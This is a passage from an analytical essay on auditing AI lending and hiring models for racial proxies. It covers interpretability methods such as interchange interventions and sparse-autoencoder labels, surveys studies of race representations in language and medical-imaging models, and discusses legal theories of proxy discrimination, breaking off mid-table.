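In an interchange intervention on F, the auditor copies the value of F from one applicant's run into another's. If F stood for membership in group B, the lender would then refuse the second applicant whenever the first belongs to group B. Interchange accuracy is the share of interventions that turn out as predicted. Because the decision depends only on F, this accuracy depends only on which applicants' values she copies.

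| Applicants whose value of F the auditor copies | "Group B" | "District D" | "Low income" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| The 520 with all three traits or none | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The 320 with exactly one of district D and low income | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| The 320 with exactly one of group B and low income | 50% | 100% | 50% |

An auditor who suspects racial discrimination has a good reason to choose the people in the third row, because the signal makes a difference for them. She would get a perfect score for "group B" and could easily think she had ruled out the other labels. A colleague interested in redlining might choose the people in the fourth row and reach the opposite conclusion with equal confidence. The label "at least two of the three traits" scores 100% in every row. An interchange intervention shows that part of a model behaves like a stated variable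 on the cases tried, so a report of the score should also say how the auditor chose the cases.

### Labels from activating examples

People, or another model, label a sparse-autoencoder feature based on the examples that activate it. Someone who labels F this way never reads the files of the 80 members of group B for whom it is inactive. Reading only the strongest examples would be worse if F is more active at three points than at two, because those examples would be the 160 people with all three traits, and every candidate label fits all of them.

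*DECODE* (2026) describes "feature absorption", where a feature seems to track a concept but fails to activate in some arbitrary cases, where a different feature activates. A feature labelled "race" might therefore miss some members of a group for reasons unrelated to race. Checking a label against new examples helps, but Joshi and colleagues point out that success shows only that the label predicts when the feature activates, not what the feature does in the model. Labels can also score well even on random structure.

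### Perfect explanations that disagree

Combining the tests could solve the problem if few explanations passed all of them. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked whether strict criteria leave only one explanation, using networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. One network computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They looked for circuits, parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour on their own, and for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logical operation.

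Researchers found 85 circuits that worked perfectly in a network computing XOR, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. They then started from two algorithms for XOR and used interchange interventions to search for parts of the network that matched them. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways to map them onto the network. Across a larger set of trained networks, fewer than 2% had exactly one valid mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one.

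An auditor of F could face a similar choice between algorithms. One refuses members of group B who have either of the other traits, but refuses everyone else only if they have both. Another refuses residents of D who have either of the other traits, and people elsewhere only if they have both. A third adds up the points. All three make the same decision for every applicant, but the first sounds like a racial double standard, the second like redlining and the third like an ordinary scorecard.

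Some kinds of ambiguity don't matter to an auditor, though. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models that were copying sequences of common or rare words. The circuits differed in structure, but connections found with one kind of word generally worked for the others too, and swapping activity between conditions showed no reliable difference in what the circuits computed. An auditor who finds two different circuits needs to decide which is the real one only if they apply different rules to applicants.

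It is also unclear how far the results from tiny networks apply to a lending model. Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when they trained a network on several tasks at once, up to about four, perhaps because it had less spare capacity. But the number of explanations rose steeply with network size, and part of a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 valid circuits.

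### When the map does the work

An interchange intervention usually requires a map between the network's activity and the variables in the proposed explanation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if this map can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task. They assume, among other things, that different inputs always produce different activity, and that each layer has some state that leads to each possible output. A sufficiently powerful map can then do the computation that the auditor attributes to the network, by working out the input from the activity, computing whatever variable the explanation needs, and converting the result into activity that produces the right output.

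In practice, even networks that can't do the task sometimes pass. Flexible maps reached over 80% interchange accuracy on untrained, randomly initialised networks in a task about whether pairs of items match. They reached 100% on randomly initialised language models in a task about which person in a sentence receives something. An auditor using such a map could therefore appear to find a variable for race in an untrained lending model.

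The usual safeguard is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate or stretch the activity but can't perform complex calculations. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that this isn't enough. They imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman but connects to nothing else. A linear map can combine this neuron with the direction that controls whether the next verb is "is" or "are". Swapping activity along the combined direction then makes it look as if gender determines whether the model uses a singular or plural verb.

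The same thing could happen to a lender whose model tracks sex only to choose between "Mr" and "Ms" in its letters. Suppose one direction in the activity records sex and another, at right angles to it, sets the credit score. Copying activity from a man's file to a woman's along the direction halfway between them adds half of any difference in the first direction to the second. This could change her score even though the model never uses sex to compute it. The researchers found such "parasite features" in existing language models on tasks involving grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

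### A theorem about proxies

*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions Made by AI Systems* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) proves a theorem that seems to extend these doubts to discrimination itself. In the paper, a decision is biased if changing the protected attribute alone would change the decision. A trait is a proxy if, in some context, we can infer the protected attribute from it with certainty, given background knowledge about which kinds of people exist. The theorem states that if the background knowledge allows for a proxy, we can construct two equivalent decision processes, one biased and the other not.

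"Equivalent" here means the two processes make the same decision for every real individual. The proof starts with an unbiased process and a real person whose proxy trait reveals her protected attribute. It then reverses the decision for a hypothetical copy of her that differs only in that attribute. The background knowledge rules out any such copy. In the simplified German credit data that Sonna and Grastien use, for example, no applicant is a single woman borrowing to buy a car. A rule that affected only such women would make a process biased without changing any real decision.

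The theorem is therefore about decisions, not internal activity. An auditor with access to both processes could tell them apart by running them on the impossible applicant. The theorem does not apply to district and income in the lender's case, because all eight combinations of the three traits occur, so no trait can be inferred with certainty from another. It does apply to the signal, which matches membership of group B exactly. A model that reads the signal and one that reads a record of membership could make the same decisions on all 1,000 applicants, but only the second would be biased under this definition. That seems a poor reason to treat the two lenders differently, and Sonna and Grastien later widen the definition to cover proxies.

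### Requirements that narrow the field

Defenders of internal tests can reply that most of these failures come from setting too low a standard for explanations. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, agree that loose mapping rules may admit too many claims about what a system represents. They suggest approaching the problem through generalisation and prediction. The 2025 experiments on flexible maps give this approach some support. When the researchers tested a map on sentences with names it had not been trained on, its accuracy was low. A map that only memorises its training cases should often fail in this way.

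Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to specify the quantity they want to know, the interventions that bear on it, and the set of explanations that those interventions can't distinguish. An auditor who followed this advice might report that F's response to the signal is known for all eight combinations of traits, and that three rules are consistent with the evidence. She would not report that she had found "the race feature".

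She could then look for an intervention on which the rules disagree. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recommends stating what a component is supposed to do and predicting from that what should change and what should stay the same. The paper draws on neuroscience, where a dramatic effect can be misleading. Silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its song immediately, but birds with permanent damage there recover.

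For F, the racial double standard requires a step that computes "district D or low income", which the model uses only for members of group B. If the auditor fixes this step at "no", the lender should approve all 320 members of group B it used to refuse, and still refuse the other 80 people. The redlining rule requires a step that computes "group B or low income". If the auditor fixes that step at "no", the lender should approve the 320 refused residents of D but not the 80 refused people who live elsewhere. A model that adds up points needs neither step. This test could single out one of the three rules, provided the auditor finds the step with a simple map and confirms the result on new applicants.

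The requirement of simplicity is harder to justify than the others. A linear map is appropriate if the model stores the relevant information linearly, but an auditor may be trying to find out whether it does. If she allows only linear maps, she may miss a variable that the model stores in another way, but more complicated maps may seem to reveal a variable that the model doesn't store. The 2025 paper on flexible maps offers no principled way to balance these risks and recommends deciding case by case.

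### What more data could settle

Some readings fit equally well only because the auditor hasn't seen cases that would distinguish them. Suppose that in one city every member of group B lived in D and had a low income, and nobody else had either trait. All three labels would fit F perfectly there, but applicants from a second city who had only some of the traits would separate them. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about sentiment and topic. If the two always change together in the data, the method they discuss can recover only a blend of them, and researchers need texts in which one changes without the other.

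The lender's 1,000 files already contain every combination of traits, so more applicants of the same eight kinds would not help. The auditor may still not know which rule the model uses to compute F, but she can investigate by intervening on the steps before F.

No test on the model could settle whether F represents membership in group B or having at least two of the traits, because both readings are compatible with the same value of F for every possible applicant and the same result for every intervention. The readings differ only on which outputs count as mistakes, and using records from outside the model to decide that would also require a theory of content.

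In a real model, it may not be obvious which kind of disagreement two auditors are having. One way to find out is to try to describe an applicant or an intervention for which their readings predict different results. If they can, they should run that test; otherwise, more access to the model won't help them agree.

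## Experiments on race and gender representations

Researchers who study how a language model represents race usually start with names. They give the model two applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare its internal activity. But a name conveys more than race, so the results often have several possible readings.

### A race subspace learned from names

In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) asked two small models to accept or reject invented applications to universities and employers. Each university application gave a grade average, the number of clubs and recommendation letters, and a name typical of Asian, Black, Latino or White Americans. Google's Gemma 2B admitted 62% of applicants with White names and about 50% of those with Black names. Telling the model not to discriminate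 made things worse. In hiring, one such instruction more than doubled Gemma's bias, and others led it to reject every applicant.

To measure bias, Nguyen and Tan gave the model the same qualifications with a name from each of the four groups and took the standard deviation of the four yes-or-no decisions. They averaged this over many profiles and multiplied by 100 to get a score between 0 and 50. Gemma scored 13.54 for admissions and 8.55 for hiring.

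They then searched for a subspace, a set of directions in activation space, that carried the effect of the name. The search uses interchange interventions. If H(s) and H(t) are the model's activity for two applicants, the intervention replaces H(t) with

H(t)′ = P⊥H(t) + P H(s)

where P keeps only the part inside the subspace and P⊥ keeps only the part outside it. Training adjusts the subspace until the model decides about the second applicant as it would if she had the first applicant's name. On new cases, the swaps produced the predicted decision up to 85% of the time in Gemma and 72% in Meta's LLaMA 3.2 3B, where guessing would score about 50%.

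The best subspace for reducing Gemma's bias had 500 of the 2,048 dimensions, nearly a quarter of the space. Replacing each applicant's values inside it with the average across races cut the bias score by 57% for admissions and 38% for hiring. Removing the subspace altogether reduced bias more for admissions, but made Gemma reject every applicant in hiring.

Nguyen and Tan compared these results with two baselines. Removing a random 500-dimensional subspace made Gemma reject everyone. Averaging all the activity at the chosen layer barely changed the bias in admissions but more than tripled it in hiring. Neither baseline averaged within a random subspace, so it is unclear how much of the improvement depended on finding the right 500 dimensions.

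The subspace learned from admissions also transferred poorly to hiring. Removing it reduced the bias score from 7.28 to 2.67, but removing a random subspace at the same layer reduced it to 3.95. When the prompt listed the same kind of information as bullet points, averaging lowered the bias score mainly because Gemma's admission rate fell from 41% to 4%, which left little room for the groups' rates to differ.

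The training also does not isolate race, despite the name "race subspace". Its target is the decision the model would make with a different name, so the subspace will include anything the name conveys that affects the decision, which could include sex, religion or class.

### What names convey besides race

The standard design comes from a 2004 experiment by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who sent employers CVs that differed only in the name. White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than Black-sounding ones, as Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) recount in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*.

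But a name also reflects the background of the parents who chose it. The economists Roland Fryer and Steven Levitt found in Californian birth records that Black children with distinctively Black names tended to come from poorer families. The sociologist Michael Gaddis reported in 2017 that people are less likely to recognise a name as Black if highly educated Black mothers tend to choose it. Researchers who pick names that clearly sound Black will therefore tend to pick names that also suggest a poorer background. An employer who ignores an applicant with such a name may be reacting to race or to family background. A model's output may also depend on either if the model was trained on text in which names appear alongside schools, jobs and neighbourhoods.

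Nguyen and Tan's own data suggest that names and race are not interchangeable for a model. In one test, they replaced the applicant's name with their stated race. The table shows Gemma's admission rates before any intervention.

| What the application included | Asian | Black | Latino | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A name typical of the group | 58% | 50% | 52% | 62% |
| The applicant's race | 68% | 57% | 71% | 19% |

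When race was stated instead of implied by a name, White applicants went from the highest admission rate to by far the lowest. The names may have conveyed class or familiarity as well as race, or training may have taught Gemma to avoid favouring people described as White without affecting how it responds to names. Either way, the effect of a name is a poor estimate of the effect of stated race in this model. Averaging within the subspace learned from names reduced the stated-race bias from 22.32 to 4.83, but averaging all the activity at that layer reduced it almost as much, to 5.05.

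Class and race can also be hard to separate in job advertisements. Kitahara and Yamaguchi drew on research into how elite firms favour candidates from privileged backgrounds to write advertisements with phrases such as "polished professional style". This wording lowered the recommendation scores that six language models gave to candidates described as non-White.

### Erasing race from hiring decisions

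If an internal direction learned from names also explained the effect of a different clue to race, that would support interpreting the direction as race. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) provides some evidence of this kind.

The researchers gave models real CVs with altered names and asked whether to interview each candidate. With a short prompt that warned against bias, the interview rates for different groups were almost equal. When they added details from a company's careers page, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared. Mistral Small 24B's gap grew from 2 points to 11. When gaps appeared, the models consistently favoured Black over White candidates and women over men, even after the researchers deleted the company's statements about diversity. The models'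 written reasoning never mentioned race or sex.

To remove the gaps, Karvonen and Marks used a separate set of invented scenarios. They averaged a model's activity for each group and took the difference between the averages as the direction for race, and did the same for gender. Then, while the model was reading CVs, they changed its activity v to

v′ = v − Σ(⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

where u is a direction of length 1, b is the midpoint between the two groups along it, and the sum runs over race and gender. This gives every candidate the same neutral value on both directions. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every setting and usually below 1. The cost on a general knowledge test ranged from 0.1 to 3.7 points.

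In another test, the CVs omitted names but listed membership of a college's alumni network. Howard and Morehouse are historically Black colleges, while Georgetown and Emory are predominantly White institutions in the same two cities and of broadly similar standing. The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges by up to 7.6 points across this test and another on selective hiring. Erasing the directions learned from the invented scenarios also greatly reduced these gaps.

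Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college may signal prestige, region or academic focus as well as race. They think race is responsible mainly because the directions came from a different dataset. This is a good argument against some of the alternatives. If the models had favoured Howard for its computing courses, there would be no obvious reason for a direction learned from names to remove the effect.

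It is a weaker argument against anything that names and colleges both convey, such as class. Suppose the invented lender's model stores the three traits as separate numbers, 0 or 1, and adds them up. The average for group B exceeds everyone else's by 1 for the signal and by 1/3 each for district and income. The direction for race is therefore (1, 1/3, 1/3), which partly represents district and income. Erasing this direction by setting everyone to the midpoint along it reduces the effect of an address in D on the points total by 5/11, or about 45%. This would happen even if the model treated an address in D identically for every group. An auditor who saw the effect of district shrink by nearly half might wrongly conclude that the effect was due to race.

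The college test also has two problems. Karvonen and Marks describe the erasure as race-specific, but their formula removes race and gender together, and Morehouse is a men's college, so removing gender could have affected the result. The intervention also changed more than the gaps. In the realistic setting, it raised Gemma-3 12B's overall acceptance rate from 53.5% to 67%, more than closing gaps of at most 12 points would explain. Erasing the same number of random directions at the same strength would help show how much of the result was specific to race and gender.

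### When the application states race

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, May 2026) tested 29 models across 177 occupations, stating each candidate's attributes instead of using names. Models trained to follow instructions were 13% more likely to select women than otherwise identical men, 8% more likely to select Black candidates than White ones, and 6% less likely to select disabled candidates than non-disabled ones. The advantage for women was about as large as the effect of an extra year of education.

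Most of these effects came from alignment, the later training that adapts a model to human norms and preferences. Wang and colleagues compared ten models before and after alignment. The advantages for women and Black candidates became about five times as large, and the penalty for disabled candidates more than doubled. All the models also became much more responsive to qualifications, so the effects may have grown partly because the models were barely making hiring decisions before alignment.

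The researchers then measured how alignment had changed each attribute's contribution to the decision in one model, Olmo-3-32B. At the final layer, the contribution of race had risen by 0.440 and that of gender by 0.267, while that of disability had fallen by 0.083. This matches the changes in hiring, where the penalty for disability had worsened. But averaged across all layers, the change for disability was slightly positive (0.049), so an auditor who reported only the average would have got the direction wrong.

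Stating a candidate's race removes the uncertainty about what a name conveys, but it remains unclear what the model infers from race. The models gave Black, female and disabled candidates more credit for the same general skills, and penalised all three groups more when the application gave no work experience. Kohler-Hausmann made a similar point about employers who interpret the same diploma differently depending on the applicant's race. The effect of the word "Black" in these applications therefore includes the effect of whatever a model infers about a Black candidate's abilities.

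Wang and colleagues contrast their results with experiments on human employers, who give equally qualified Black candidates 32% fewer positive responses. Those experiments usually convey race through names, so part of the difference in results may come from using names instead of labels, rather than from differences between people and models.

### Equal approvals, different internal activity

A model can also treat two groups equally while its internal activity differs between them. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, tested this with 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications. The applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan and county, but one had a typically White name and the other a typically Black name. Google's Gemma-3-12B approved 27.27% of the applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. It made different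 decisions in only 22 pairs, favouring the White name in 12 and the Black name in 10. Its confidence didn't differ significantly between the groups either.

The researchers then averaged the difference in activity between the two applications in each pair. The length of this average difference grew from almost 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. It was about 1% as large as the overall activity at the two layers where they compared them.

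To see whether the difference could affect decisions, they added multiples of it to the model's activity as it processed 32 applications with White names that it had approved. In some middle layers, adding 40 times the difference turned almost all approvals into refusals. That addition is about 40% as large as the activity, far more than a change of name would produce. The experiment shows that the model could respond to this direction, but the matched pairs are better evidence of how it treats ordinary applications.

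The direction's meaning is also uncertain. If it simply represented an applicant as Black and therefore riskier, steering the other way should have turned some refusals into approvals, but it rarely did. Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that the model has learned a one-sided association between race and creditworthiness. Another possibility is that any strong disturbance pushes the model towards refusal, since it already refuses 73% of applications without steering.

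They tried to rule out such explanations by repeating the experiment with pairs of names from the same racial group. These differences had much less effect, but they were also much smaller, so multiplying them by the same number produced a smaller addition. The fairest comparison would use additions of equal length. The same-race pairs also can't rule out class as an explanation. If the names in each pair were drawn at random from one group, class differences would tend to cancel out in the average, whereas a class difference between typical Black and White names would remain in the average across Black-White pairs.

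The results varied between models. In Qwen2.5-14B, steering was more effective on applications with Black names than on those with White names. In Llama-3.1-8B, it mostly stopped the model from giving a coherent answer, which suggests that disturbance at least partly explains the result. Tripathy and Buckmann also found that deliberate attacks could make Gemma treat the two sets of names differently.

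They applied sparse autoencoders to Gemma at four layers and found no feature with a racial meaning. They propose that the information is spread across many features, or that their autoencoders, with about 16,000 features each, were too small to isolate it. A third possibility is that the direction derived from names represents a mixture of things, for which "race" would be a poor label.

In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) derived a direction for expertise, which avoided having to label a direction "race". They found it by comparing statements such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with statements by beginners, then measured how far a model's activity pointed in that direction when users mentioned their race, gender or income. Steering Gemma-2-2B one way along the direction raised its hiring rate from 49.6% to 74.6%, and steering it the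 other way lowered the rate to 24.8%.

The paper reports that expertise scores varied between demographic groups even when the model's behaviour did not. In the hiring test, for example, hiring rates did not differ significantly. But the evidence on race and gender is mixed, because the caption to the main chart reports no significant differences between these groups. The scores also didn't follow the usual stereotypes, as Gemma-2-9B gave high scores to low-income, Hispanic and Black users. "Expertise" may be the wrong label in Llama-3-8B, where rejected candidates often had higher scores than accepted ones.

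All three models changed the reading level of their answers depending on whether users said they had a high or low income, but race and gender made little difference. If models respond to class, a researcher who finds that they respond to names can't assume they are responding to race rather than class.

### Features that respond to more than race

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, used sparse autoencoders to find a candidate race feature in two Gemma-2 models reading hospital discharge summaries. They trained a probe to predict whether a patient was Black or White, then looked for the feature that contributed most to its predictions. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race, but this feature alone predicted it with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one.

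The feature fired strongly on "Black" and "African American". It also fired on conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy, and on incarceration, gunshot wounds and cocaine use. "Black patient" is a natural label for the feature, but the same examples would also support a label about the circumstances in which some Black patients appear in American medical records.

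Ahsan and Wallace next asked the models whether a patient might become belligerent. Increasing the activity of the feature for Black patients raised the share of "yes" answers by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. The equivalent features for White patients had little effect. Models steered with the first feature usually also described the patient as Black, but none of their written explanations mentioned race.

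Ahsan and Wallace say that the intervention changed only the patient's race, but the feature's activating examples make this doubtful. If the feature also carries information about violence and prison, increasing it may suggest belligerence directly. The model could give the same answers whether it inferred danger from race or received information about violence along with race.

Removing the feature worked well in a simple task. When asked to invent patients who abused cocaine, the smaller model made 88% of them Black. An instruction to avoid stereotypes lowered this to 64%, and removing the feature lowered it to 46%. But on real clinical notes, removing a wider set of seven to nine race features hardly changed the answers, even though adding "African-American" or "white" to the notes changed them slightly. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race may be entangled with medical concepts in realistic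 tasks. If so, an auditor who uses the autoencoder to find proxies for race would still have to work out whether a feature for a disease was also serving as a feature for race.

Single neurons show a similar mixture. Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, trained probes to recognise racial groups in three language models and looked for neurons that contributed to the probes' directions. They interpreted each neuron by finding the words it made more likely. Some of these neurons promoted words such as "Black" and "African", but others promoted the names of countries, Chinese surnames or words about colonialism.

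They also compared medical notes that stated a patient's race with notes that mentioned only a language or country. The two kinds of notes led to partly different neurons. In the notes that didn't state race, the direction for "White" was closely associated with Russia in all three models, because Russian was the most common language among the White patients in the dataset. A probe could classify those patients correctly even if its direction mostly represented speaking Russian.

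Hu and colleagues then asked each model to infer patients' race from these indirect clues and tried to correct its most common mistake. Reversing the neurons linked to explicit racial labels worked better than reversing those linked to languages and countries. This makes sense, since the task was to produce a racial label. Hu and colleagues did not test which neurons would matter if the model were choosing a treatment.

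### Race in medical images

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, a 2022 study led by Judy Gichoya, showed that neural networks can identify a patient's race from a chest X-ray, which doctors can't do. Differences in body mass, age and tissue density didn't explain most of the models' success. Body mass index predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, while image models scored between 0.92 and 0.99 among patients with similar body mass. Image models had an AUC of 0.81 on mammograms, compared with 0.61 for age and tissue density together.

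Later studies link race prediction to image features that have little to do with the organ being examined. *RadDiff* (2026), which uses AI to describe differences between sets of X-rays, attributes race prediction largely to non-biological factors such as how staff took the image. In *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, classifiers that predicted race from heart scans relied mainly on areas outside the heart, and cropping the images tightly around the heart reduced their accuracy almost to chance. An internal feature that predicts race in such a model might therefore respond to equipment, positioning or surrounding tissue.

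A second dispute is whether models that diagnose disease use this information. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that it was unclear how to establish this, and explored several methods, including adjusting the mix of patients in the test data and retraining parts of a disease model to predict race. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) summarises research of this kind. Small differences between racial groups remained in the models' activity after researchers accounted for factors such as age and disease. Models trained to detect a disease also encoded race about as strongly as a model trained on everyday photographs. If disease training had taught the models to rely on race, we would expect them to encode it more strongly.

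A study of breast density supports this interpretation. *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques* retrained three density models to predict race and obtained AUCs of about 0.79 to 0.83. The AUCs were similar whether or not the original training data had included patients of different races. Researchers could therefore recover race even from a model that could not have learned a connection between race and breast density, because its training patients did not vary in race.

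*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* found information about age, race and sex in models for X-rays, eye scans and skin images, and argues that encoding these attributes leads to unfair differences in performance. But image quality or the mix of diseases could produce both the encoding and these differences.

Unequal errors can also arise when a model detects disease equally well in each group. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) tested 299 chest X-ray models at two hospitals. None showed a significant racial difference in AUC, so they ranked sick patients above healthy ones about equally well in each group. But with the same cut-off for a positive result, false-alarm rates differed significantly by race in 259 models at one hospital and 140 at the other. Training the underlying image model on racially balanced data didn't remove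 the difference. Healthy patients in one group scored higher, possibly because a model used race or because the groups' images differed in other ways.

Tools for detecting such problems can also mislead. *ShortKit-ML*, a collection of 13 methods for finding demographic shortcuts in medical models, includes three that always reported a shortcut in data that contained none. Its developers recommend checking whether several methods agree, but agreement that a model encodes demographic information wouldn't establish that the model uses it. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026), which studied patient privacy rather than diagnosis, found that how strongly a model encoded a patient's demographics did not predict how vulnerable that patient was to a privacy leak.

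### Which results would favour "race"

Most of these studies found some trace of race or sex inside the models they examined, but the trace affected decisions in only some of those models. An auditor who finds such a trace has therefore learned little about whether her model discriminates. The favoured group also varied. Nguyen and Tan's Gemma model favoured White names, while the larger models that Karvonen and Marks tested favoured Black ones. Results from one model are therefore a poor guide to another, even when researchers give the internal features the same label.

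Equal outputs are better evidence, but only for the kinds of application the auditor has tested. The hiring models looked fair until Karvonen and Marks added a description of the employer. Gemma-3 might not have approved the two groups equally if the mortgage study had varied its prompts in the same way. Internal differences can help an auditor decide where to look for such failures, as long as she checks the suspected failure on realistic applications and not by steering the model at 40 times the natural strength.

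The evidence that these internal features represent race in particular is weaker. Directions learned from names may also encode class, neurons that predict race in medical notes may represent language or country, and features in heart scans may depend on what surrounds the heart. The transfer from names to colleges is the most promising result, because a direction that tracked only the sound of a name should not affect how the model judges a CV with no name on it. This result would favour "race" over "class" only if intervening on the same direction also left the effects of purely economic clues, such as a stated income, largely unchanged.

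## Does liability depend on which reading is right?

An auditor may be unable to tell whether F tracks race, neighbourhood or income. This may not matter if a court would reach the same verdict under all three labels. Whether the verdict would be the same depends on what the applicant has to prove. One could also argue that courts should never ask what a model's features represent.

### The case for ignoring the label

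A disparate impact claim starts from outcomes, and renaming F doesn't change the lender's approval rates. Some disparate treatment claims don't depend on the label either, including those of the 160 people whom the lender would have approved without the signal of group B.

Swisher argues, partly on practical grounds, that whether a decision-maker "used" race is the wrong question for algorithms in general. Courts look for a purpose, and an optimisation process has none. A plaintiff looking for the responsible input may find that a hundred inputs produced the disparity together. If she singles out zip code, the employer can answer that it predicts commuting time.

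Swisher also borrows the philosopher Ian Hacking's idea of an "interactive kind", a category that changes the people placed in it. Borrowers whom a model labels high-risk pay more for credit, which makes them more likely to get into difficulty. The invented lender's refusals could similarly keep district D poor, whatever F represents. Swisher therefore wants courts to consider both how much a classification reveals about race and whether it harms people.

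*Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* (2026) is more optimistic about existing law. It argues that plaintiffs lose because they can't see what they are challenging, and that algorithms could make disparities easier to expose. An auditor can run the lender's model on 1,000 files as often as she likes, but she can't do that with a loan officer.

These arguments are strong wherever an applicant can bring a disparate-impact claim. But Swisher's measure gives the same score to a lender that targets group B and one that refuses poor people, if their approval rates match. Many people think the first lender does something worse, and both American and European law make its conduct harder to justify. Swisher's test would also need new legislation, and borrowers have to rely on the existing rules until it passes.

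### The case for needing a label

The federal credit rule in force since July 2026 requires a borrower who objects to a neutral criterion to show that it functions as a proxy and that someone intended it to. Suppose the lender deletes the signal of group B, and its model relies on district and income. The rule allows the model to screen for income, but the borrower may have a claim if it is screening for group B. A court seems to need to know what the criteria stand for in order to tell these cases apart.

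Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, gives an example that shows the difference clearly. A bank is barred from refusing loans because of marital status, but its model uses a change of surname and the number of joint bank accounts to predict default. When a statistician adds marital status to the model, neither fact helps predict default any longer. The model was using them to identify divorced people, and it is hard to explain a divorced applicant's complaint without saying so.

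The best argument for this view is that disparate treatment and disparate impact would otherwise merge. Disparate treatment is hard to justify because the decision-maker acts on the protected attribute itself. A court that couldn't distinguish acting on race from acting on something correlated with race would have to apply the strict standard to both or to neither.

But the label matters less than this suggests, because the borrower must also prove intent. If nobody at the lender meant to disadvantage group B, her claim fails without the court having to interpret F. If someone chose F in order to exclude group B, that choice is good evidence that F works as a proxy, even if it also tracks other things.

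The feature's label would determine liability if a court treated the model's internal content as the lender's own reason. A feature representing group B would then be like a loan officer thinking about race. Hellman mentions that some algorithmic processes may be similar enough to acting for a reason to count as doing so, but leaves the question open.

### Hellman's account of a proxy

Hellman argues that we decide whether a trait is a proxy by deciding how to treat it. People use the word "proxy" for statistical links, for links that past discrimination explains, and for traits that someone deliberately uses to pick out a group. All are ordinary uses, and she sees no way to show that one of them is the correct one. She therefore defines a proxy as a trait that we should treat as if it were the protected attribute. Under this definition, using a proxy isn't automatically wrong, but it needs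 the same strong justification as using race.

Whether we should treat one thing as a proxy for another depends on the context. In Hellman's example, a club lets absent members vote by proxy. A member makes someone her proxy by choosing them and signing a form, whether or not their opinions correlate. If the rules let the club's president choose instead, the person chosen would be her proxy under the rules but not in the sense that matters, because a vote should be an exercise of the voter's own autonomy. This judgement depends on what voting is for. Judgements about proxies in discrimination similarly depend on what discrimination is and why the law protects some attributes.

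Hellman uses Lily Hu's distinction between reasons and causes to discuss what discrimination is. Suppose Jack consciously rejects race as a factor in hiring but unconsciously rates Jamal, who is black, below Jane, who is white. Jack has discriminated if discrimination by race means that race caused the worse treatment, but not if it means taking race as a reason. On the reasons view, machine learning would almost never involve proxies, because a model doesn't take anything as a reason. Only a person who deliberately chose a trait to select a group could be using a proxy. The causes view is compatible with statistical, historical and intentional accounts of proxies.

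Hellman accepts the causes view. She thinks the law protects race and sex because treating people differently on these grounds is more likely to demean them, so a trait is a proxy if using it expresses something similar. By this test, excluding graduates of a women's college uses a proxy, and excluding residents of a particular zip code plausibly does too. Preferring applicants whose parents didn't go to college does not, even if the university's aim is to admit more Black and Latino students. The Justice Department's 2025 memorandum appears to treat such a preference as an unlawful proxy. Hellman and the department could therefore agree about the university's policy, its effects and its motives and still disagree about whether it uses a proxy.

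Hellman's account lets courts avoid some disputes about what race is. If an employer refuses to hire wheelchair users, it makes no legal difference whether using a wheelchair is part of a disability or a proxy for one. Similarly, people could disagree about whether living in D is part of what race is and still agree to treat a refusal to lend there as racial discrimination. She concedes that this won't resolve every case, because some traits that partly constitute race may not qualify as proxies.

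However, her theory of what demeans people is hard to apply to F. Few people would know that F existed, and having at least two of three traits has no public meaning, so it is unclear what a refusal based on F would express. Her theory may therefore allow the use of hidden features but not of familiar ones such as zip codes. Someone who accepts the same audit results but thinks the law protects race because exclusion adds to existing disadvantage would care more that F excludes 80% of group B, and would probably treat F as race.

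Lenders already make such decisions informally. Sharma cites research in which practitioners described keeping "green and yellow and red lists for variables" and complained that regulators gave them no concrete metrics. A compliance officer can decide to put a variable on the green list without knowing what it represents.

### Legal tests applied to F

The table shows how several tests apply to the lender's original model, which takes the signal of group B as an input. The California definition covers employment, so its row uses a hypothetical employer that screens job applicants with F.

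| Test | Facts required | Would relabelling F change the result? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
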